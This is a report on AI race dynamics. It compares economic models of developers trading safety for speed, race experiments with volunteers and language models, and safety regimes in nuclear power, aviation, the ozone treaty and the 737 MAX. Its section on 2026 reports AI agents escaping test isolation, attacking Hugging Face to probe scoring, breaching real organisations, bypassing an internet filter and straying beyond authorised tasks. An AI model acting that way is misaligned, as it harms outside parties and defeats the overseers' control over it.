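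Armstrong and colleagues warned about disclosing how capable each rival is. Their warning does not apply to publishing methods, because nobody can stay ahead once everyone has the same ones. But in practice, publication falls well short of that ideal. Gan points out that a delay restores part of the head start, that companies will keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read the findings too.

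### Do more competitors make things worse?

In the main version of Gan's model, adding developers increases both the share of compute spent on capability research and the chance of catastrophe. Two developers spend 11% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, the share rises to 50%. With four, it reaches the maximum of 95%, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

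*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but its model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, whereas Gan's gives each newcomer its own compute. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

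Polborn, one of the three, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its version of a technology. A looser version is more powerful and more likely to win, but past some unknown point it kills everyone, so safety depends only on the loosest version.

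When the danger depends only on the most reckless player, nobody has a reason to be stricter than that player, since doing so would reduce their chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. If everyone abandons all restrictions, nobody gains by restoring them alone, so total recklessness is always an equilibrium, though there may also be better ones.

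In the best equilibrium, catastrophe becomes less likely as more players join. In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a catastrophe, and a technology that is 10% more powerful multiplies a player's odds against a rival by 1.33. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 6.1% with three. His formula gives 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten, but it rules out gains only from small changes in recklessness, and players in those larger groups would gain from a big jump. His general condition rules out those gains too, which raises the figures to about 4.7% and 3.4%, so the danger still falls as players join, but more slowly.

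If the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, a race is most dangerous with two players. With many players, each one gains little by taking slightly more risk, because it still has to beat all the others. Its loss in a catastrophe stays about the same, because it dies however many others die with it. If the prize is worth more than that loss, adding a third player makes the race more dangerous.

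The models differ mainly in how much of the danger a developer creates falls on the developer itself, and in whether that share shrinks as rivals join. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join. In the main version of Gan's model, each of *N* developers causes one *N*th of the industry's danger, so each developer's contribution shrinks as rivals join. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond the current limit bears the full rise in the risk of its own destruction, however many rivals it has.

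Gan also tries a version in which each developer's contribution to the danger is fixed. His formulas then give very different hurdles, meaning the danger that a month's delay must remove before a racing developer accepts it:

| Developers | Contribution shrinks as rivals join | Contribution is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

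With fixed contributions, developers become slightly less eager to race once there are more than three. But the total danger still rises throughout Gan's calculations, which run from one developer to five, because each developer adds danger of its own. Danger doesn't add up this way in Polborn's model, where ten reckless players are no more dangerous than one.

Fixed contributions seem closest to reality, because each new company with its own powerful systems is another place where something can go wrong. If so, more competitors do make a catastrophe more likely, even if no company becomes more careless. Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the keenest existing player. In practice, the more companies there are, the more likely one is to be exceptionally reckless, and in his model one such company is enough to make the race more dangerous.

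None of this shows that mergers would be good overall, because these models leave out what a sole developer might do with its power and much of what competition does for customers.

### Racing for something worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms if there are fewer of them than this, but if there are more, they spend so little on safety that the expected value is negative. They race anyway because, as Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

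*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains a simple version of this reasoning, in which two sides each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Suppose deployment has an 80% chance of being safe and lowers the deployer's payoff by 10, a disaster lowers each side's payoff by 200, and the winner takes the whole prize, worth 30. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −26, which is bad but better than the −0.2 × 200 = −40 expected from letting the rival deploy.

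The expected loss of 40 is the same either way, so deploying first beats following whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deploying first is worth doing for its own sake only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If a disaster causes a loss of 400 instead, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from deploying first.

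This gets worse when one side believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, preventing the rival from deploying is worth an extra 20, twice the cost of deployment. That side would go first even if the prize were worthless, and a greater fear of disaster would make it more eager to do so.

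A smaller accident could make developers more cautious, as many people expect. *Strategic Preemption* rejects this because the accident would leave the winner-takes-all prize intact. But even in the paper's own formula, the lower limit on the prize for which the sides would deploy depends on how safe they think deployment is. If an accident halved their estimate of the chance that deployment is safe from 80% to 40%, the limit would double from 12.5 to 25. They would then no longer deploy for a prize of 20, though they still would for one of 30. An accident could also lead governments to change the game itself by imposing penalties or sharing out the prize. In the example, the loser would have to get about 44% of the prize for both sides to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

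Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about caution by a single company. According to the University of Chicago Harris School account, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but make it more dangerous only when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can use them to increase both safety and speed. This complicates the case for restricting compute. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The order matters because subsidising a crowded industry would add to the danger.

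### When fear does slow developers down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about fear. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, and each can see what the other is doing. Safety research and institutions advance at their own steady speed, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what they can handle. A firm is "pacing" when it advances only as fast as safety does.

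Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by half of 2 − 1, or 0.5. When the rate of disaster is below 0.5, both firms find racing worth the danger, and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of half of 2, or 1. When the rate of disaster is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival keeps racing, at least for a while, so both firms always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

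A large enough danger rules out unrestrained racing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* but makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption*, where holding back prevents nothing. In *Strategic Preemption*, each side compares deploying now with its rival deploying now, and the disaster is equally likely either way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses stops the danger from growing, and a rival that catches up has its own reason to pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to better describe a period in which one developer has a clear lead or both can watch each other. *Strategic Preemption* fits the last moment before a rival deploys, when it is too late for restraint to help.

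When the danger is low, both firms would lose profits by pacing, so a lack of trust between them is no longer the problem. A common rule might still be justified, but only by the harm to people outside the firms.

### Hidden progress

These results change if firms can hide their progress. In one version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead during the delay and keep it after its rival finds out and responds. Below the lower danger limit, pacing fails however short the delay, and above the upper limit it can survive any delay. Between the limits, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

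The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the danger. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3 and a constant rate of disaster, the paper's formula makes it about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Firms that think the danger is fairly modest therefore have the greatest need to see inside each other's laboratories. The paper suggests an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, who could report progress before deployment.

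*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is less optimistic about openness. A leader can take its time as long as it sees that its rival is far from ready, but a side that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, so that a side is less alarmed to discover it is behind.

### What the models imply for policy

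The models cover different policies, and some entries below follow from a model's assumptions rather than from a calculation in the paper.

| Model | Consolidation | Limits on resources | Cautious public developer | Common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Going from three developers to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53% | Total compute is outside the developers' control; only its division varies | Not modelled; one restrained private developer brings about a quarter of a common rule's benefit | A limit on research shares cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% |
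| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reduces the pressure for speed and can improve welfare | Slow arrival, but can make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms | Can help, partly by making private firms more careful | Reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so firms may support them |
| Polborn | Harmful if it leaves two players; a sole developer would be safer | Not modelled directly; a high cost for the risky activity would restrain players | Not modelled; the most reckless player sets the risk | Effective only if they bind the most reckless player |
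| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Not modelled; without a rival, a developer would weigh the disaster again | Not modelled | Not modelled | Voluntary pauses fail; prize-sharing or a large enough penalty for unsafe deployment can work |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Not modelled; there are always two firms | Not modelled | Not modelled | Two firms may pace without one if the danger is high; at low danger they race unless someone else stops them |

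## Do people and companies behave as the race models predict?

Race models assume that developers work out their best choice and then make it. Researchers have tested a simple AI race on paid volunteers and on language models, and two economists have measured what happens when scientists race to publish. There is much less evidence about AI developers themselves. Several paused some of their work in 2026, which a simple reading of the models would not predict.

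### An AI race played for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online volunteers and gave each one an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

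Players also earned a few points each round. If both chose Safe, each got 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing those earnings.

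Choosing Unsafe is very tempting even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe end level with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points. When the maximum risk is 90%, a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player's expected payoff is about 99 points, while the rival gets 8.6. Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same sharp cutoff between winning and losing.

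Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. They preregistered two predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very risky bet, and this choice did not predict how they played.

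The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. The lower risk may have had a modest effect, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

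### Following the rival

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that players tended to follow their rival. If a player chose Safe in the last round, is about level with the rival, and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance rises to about 65% when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it rises to only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

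The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for a player who was one step behind than for one who was level. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on what else the analysis includes. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. This may be partly mechanical, because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead.

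If people do follow their rivals, they are treating the race more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and letting each side see how careful the other is might help. But the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. They have not yet tested monitoring, binding promises or liability in the game.

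The experiment also cannot show whether people hold back for fear of a disaster that would hit everyone, because only the winner lost earnings in a setback.

### How far people were from the theory

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players compare results and copy strategies that earn more. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what this model predicts when players nearly always copy the more successful strategy:

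| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices in the model | Unsafe choices by volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Real players were far less extreme than the model predicted, and they hardly reacted to an increase in risk that should have completely changed their behaviour. The model comes close to matching them only when it assumes that players have a very weak tendency to copy more successful strategies. At the best-fitting setting, a player who sees another strategy earn 20 points more switches to it just 55% of the time. The volunteers shared the general temptation that the theory describes, but it predicted poorly how much risk they would take.

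A company has far more at stake than £2 and can pay people to study its options, so it might behave more as the model predicts. But the volunteers knew the exact odds of a setback, which no AI developer does.

### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, who include Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the volunteers. Over the first five rounds, the volunteers chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

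The volunteers varied much more among themselves than most of the models did. When the researchers sorted all the play into eleven common patterns, they found volunteers in all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than the volunteers did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Instructions could affect the models' choices more than the rules of the game did. The researchers told some models that they were running a company whose executive had a particular attitude to risk. Changing the description of that attitude from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

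The team also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model chose it steadily more often as the number of players grew. This is weak evidence about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers' main test of this used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on labels that should not matter. When the researchers replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, changing the background story affected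 its choices only when P meant Safe.

The study shows that different AI models can behave very differently under the same payoffs, and that a sentence of instructions can affect their behaviour more than the payoffs do. It cannot show which model is safer in ordinary use. It also provides little evidence about how AI companies behave, because their boards, managers and investors consider much more than a table of points when they make decisions.

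### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and most of the credit goes to whoever publishes a structure first. A team that takes longer can produce a better structure but risks being beaten to publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this trade-off using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when each team collected its data, when it submitted its structure, and how the structure scored on several objective measures of quality.

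Hill and Stein could not observe how worried each team was about rivals, so they predicted how often other scientists would cite each project's result. They based these predictions on facts known before the project began, such as the species a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared projects near the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects near the 10th.

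The promising projects were about 60% more likely to involve a race between teams, although races were still uncommon (roughly 10% of promising projects, compared with 6% of less promising ones). Teams finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years. The quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the middle of the range to the bottom quarter. The same lead scientist also did lower-quality work on more promising projects, so the difference is not explained by careless scientists choosing fashionable topics.

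Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but these measures don't capture every difficulty. So Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first.

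Structural-genomics groups finish more than a year faster than ordinary laboratories on average, largely because they rarely write a paper about the structure, so comparing average speeds would be misleading. Hill and Stein instead compared how each group's speed and quality changed as projects became more promising. Ordinary laboratories sped up, while structural-genomics groups slowed down slightly. The two produced work of similar quality on the least promising projects, but ordinary laboratories fell behind in quality on more promising ones. From these differences, they estimate that competition makes the most promising projects over four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality than the least promising.

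That estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty rises with a project's promise by the same amount for both kinds of team. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 cautious because structural-genomics groups probably also care somewhat about being first.

One result fits less well. Projects that turned out to have a rival were about five months faster than others, but hardly any worse. Hill and Stein argue that the fear of a rival is what matters, and scientists often don't know whether they have one. This is plausible, but it means the finding about quality depends on indirect measures of competition. Another such test used the fact that human proteins attract more races than similar proteins from other species. The extra competition went with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. This is good evidence only if human proteins don't differ in other ways that affect quality,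 such as funding.

They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists, telling some that another team was very probably working on the same project and others that this was very unlikely. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned checks was only 3.4% lower. Most results were similar in other fields, from ecology to optics. People may not do what they say in a survey, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed this one. Still, the answers suggest that scientists facing a rival cut the time they spend on a project much more than they cut checks, or at least that they are more willing to admit to cutting time.

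The rewards for coming first need not be enormous to make people rush. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners got more attention. This suggests that AI developers could rush even if the company that came second would still do good business.

The structural-genomics groups are also direct evidence that changing the reward can change behaviour without changing the technology. But rushed protein structures are much easier to fix than a catastrophe. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

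### What AI developers did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

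OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to prepare models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.

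In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks.

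OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The new pause also covered testing the most capable models and running them with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

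These pauses seem to have set the developers back only a little, so they may not contradict the race models, even though no common rule required them and rivals were still releasing new systems. In Gan's main case, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a developer, so OpenAI would have lost about 1.4% if the two-week August pause had delayed all its work, which it did not. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after restarting its largest run. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much ground either. By the end of September, its new Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

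The pauses also followed incidents that gave the companies selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other businesses may lose customers and face lawsuits, whatever it thinks about catastrophe. Nielsen's safety loop would predict a pause in these circumstances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would too, because in its model a company may pause alone once the danger is high enough, and an incident can persuade a company that the danger is higher than it thought.

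The September pause is harder to reconcile with the race models, because OpenAI stopped much more of its work, gave up a planned release, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A pause like that would be real evidence against the more pessimistic models only if it continued while rivals overtook the company.

Public pauses are also a biased sample, because a company can skip a test without announcing it. The incidents may have come from haste, as the models would suggest, or from mistakes that a developer without rivals would also have made. Hill and Stein could compare laboratories with teams that had little reason to be first, but there is no such team among frontier developers.

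The companies seem to doubt how much they can slow down on their own. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and by September the heads of both companies were calling for the industry to control its pace together.

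## What has worked in other dangerous industries?

Nuclear operators, pilots and governments whose countries used CFCs once had incentives to do less for safety than would have been best for everyone. In each case, new rules changed those incentives, and people behaved differently. But aircraft certification, which had a good record, failed while a manufacturer was trying to catch up with its rival.

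### Nuclear operators that grade each other

Before 1979, American nuclear companies paid the full cost of their own precautions, but much of the benefit went to other operators because the public judged the industry as a whole. Few companies acted as if this shared reputation mattered. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered nuclear power as a model for the oil industry. It quoted an account by Joseph Rees in which each nuclear company behaved like an "island unto itself".

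In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Fertel (2009), head of the industry's policy organisation, told the Senate in his *Statement for the Record* that at least a dozen studies had found no direct effect on the health of people nearby. But the clean-up took about 14 years and cost about $1 billion, and the public and regulators turned against every operator, including the careful ones. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all.

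INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are on loan for that one inspection, never from the company that runs the plant. The team spends two weeks on site and then writes a detailed report, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 must explain it at the meeting, and a 5 leads to a shutdown. In 2011, about 40% of the grades were 1s, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

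Insurance also gives plant operators a financial reason to listen to INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures operators against damage to their own plants, charges less for plants with top INPO grades. The National Commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss dropping any member that left INPO. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

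The industry did improve. Fertel quotes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, as reporting that over about two decades unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident and placed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison.

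Opinions differ sharply on what deserves the credit. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, credits INPO and insurance arrangements that made operators pay for each other's accidents, and he has little respect for the NRC's inspectors. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the campaign group Project on Government Oversight, also attacks the NRC, citing "high priority" safety problems that had gone unresolved for nearly 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised INPO and asked whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them.

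INPO and the NRC probably needed each other. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, but only the NRC could close the plant. The company's leaders didn't lose their jobs until 1988, after the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down and an INPO panel had condemned the company's plan for reopening it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that INPO had leaked damaging information about the company to the NRC.

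Two other circumstances made INPO's job easier. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly sells no electricity, so much of what INPO asked for also made money. Most electricity companies at the time served separate regions, so an operator lost few customers by helping another improve.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned only its own pilots.

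Pilots had good reasons to keep quiet about near misses. Suppose a pilot who strays from the correct altitude has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught. Reporting the mistake makes a penalty almost certain, and the benefit goes to strangers on other flights. In a 1966 speech, which doc.surf describes, the American air safety official Bobbie Allen called the industry's unused information about incidents a "sleeping giant". He said it went unused because people feared lawsuits and punishment.

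The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting scheme in April 1975. The scheme had a basic flaw, because the FAA also punishes pilots. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union said that someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports, and suggested NASA, the space agency. NASA had experts on human error and no power over pilots' licences. It took over the work and opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

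The FAA pays for the system, and NASA runs it and protects the identities of people who report. The FAA also grants them limited immunity from penalties, though not for crimes or accidents. In the example above, the pilot is now better off reporting, because doing so protects the pilot in the one case in twenty where the FAA finds out some other way.

Aviation safety reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and Connell (2016), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, put the total at over 1.3 million. These figures measure people's willingness to report, and partly their wish for immunity, but not how many crashes the reports prevented. That effect is hard to isolate because aircraft, navigation and training also improved over the same decades. The system also has to alert others to the hazards reported, and a joint evaluation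 by the FAA and NASA found that this process needed improvement.

### A treaty that made joining pay

CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they escape. A country that gave them up therefore paid the whole cost but received only a small share of the benefit, which is why the OECD describes ozone as a tragedy of the commons. An agreement among only some countries might have achieved little, because factories could have moved to countries outside it.

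To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. In 1990, members also gave poorer countries more time and created a Multilateral Fund to help them pay for the change.

An invented example shows how the two measures work together. Suppose it costs a country 100 to replace CFCs, and the resulting improvement in the ozone layer is worth 20 to it. If it stays out, it earns 30 by selling cheap CFC products to members. Joining is therefore worth −80 and staying out is worth 30. If the members ban the trade, the country loses the 30 and another 40 of its existing business, so staying out is worth −40, which is still better than joining. If the fund then pays 60 of the replacement cost, joining is worth −20, and the country joins.

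By about 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and every member of the United Nations has since done so. They have phased out nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But smugglers ran a thriving black market in CFCs in the early years, and more recent evidence suggests that some illegal production continued.

The first targets were modest. Jehn (2026) credits strict monitoring and regular meetings at which members could raise the targets as the science improved. In 1990, the members agreed to aim for a complete phase-out by 2000. This approach suits problems that are not yet well understood, because nobody has to agree on the final limit at the start.

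Accounts differ on why countries joined. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* emphasises the trade ban, which took away the competitive advantage of staying out. For China, Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, give the fund a key role. They add that the government wanted to look responsible and the agency in charge wanted a larger remit. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also stresses the fund and technology transfer, but doubts that other treaties can copy the result.

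The timing suggests that the fund did more than the trade limits to persuade China and India to join. Both joined only after the members had agreed to create the fund, although the trade limits had been in the treaty from the start. Neither measure would have been affordable without the substitutes that Du Pont and other companies expected to sell.

### How rivalry undermined aircraft certification

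The FAA has long allowed engineers who work for manufacturers to do some of its checking, because it cannot match the industry's expertise. The National Commission mentioned these engineers, alongside INPO, as examples of self-policing. Under a later programme that Congress required, the FAA delegates part of the certification process to manufacturers such as Boeing, according to Good Morning America. The weakness is that the people who check the aircraft work for the company that wants it approved.

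The pressure on Boeing grew when Airbus launched a new airliner, the A320neo. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots the software existed. Pilots could not report problems with software they didn't know about, so a confidential reporting system could do little here.

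The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to force two of the aircraft into repeated dives, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes. The crashes killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports the main congressional inquiry into the aircraft's two crashes. It blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, pressure to keep production moving, secrecy at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in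 five months.

Delegation alone does not explain the failure. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that nearly all manufacturers use it, and most delegated approvals do not end in disaster. The article also reports that the FAA sided with Boeing against its own inspectors' recommendations. Delegation probably became dangerous because Boeing had an unusually strong reason to hurry and the FAA had stopped challenging the company.

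### Which conditions does AI development have?

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on five conditions that might explain success.

| | Nuclear operators | Aviation reporting | Ozone treaty | 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes, 26 companies by 2011 | No, many thousands of people | Few large CFC producers, many countries | Yes, two main rivals | Yes, for now |
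| Visible failures | Yes | Crashes were visible, near misses were not | Only through scientific measurement | Only after the crashes | Some |
| Regulator in the background | Strong | Strong | No world regulator, but members could restrict trade | Present, but too deferential | Weak in the United States |
| Substitute product | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes, but a rival sold it | No safer equivalent |
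| Shared reputation | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |

None of the five was fully present in all three successes. But each success involved an outside power that could penalise the old behaviour or make the new behaviour easier. The NRC could close a plant, the FAA could waive a penalty, and the treaty's members could restrict trade and pay for substitutes. This is only a rough guide, because four famous cases are a small sample.

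There are few AI developers, which should make agreement easier. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that a small group of American companies could control most of the frontier market, and that agreement will become harder as more companies reach the frontier. Smaller companies see a danger in this, and the head of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the American leaders of forming a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

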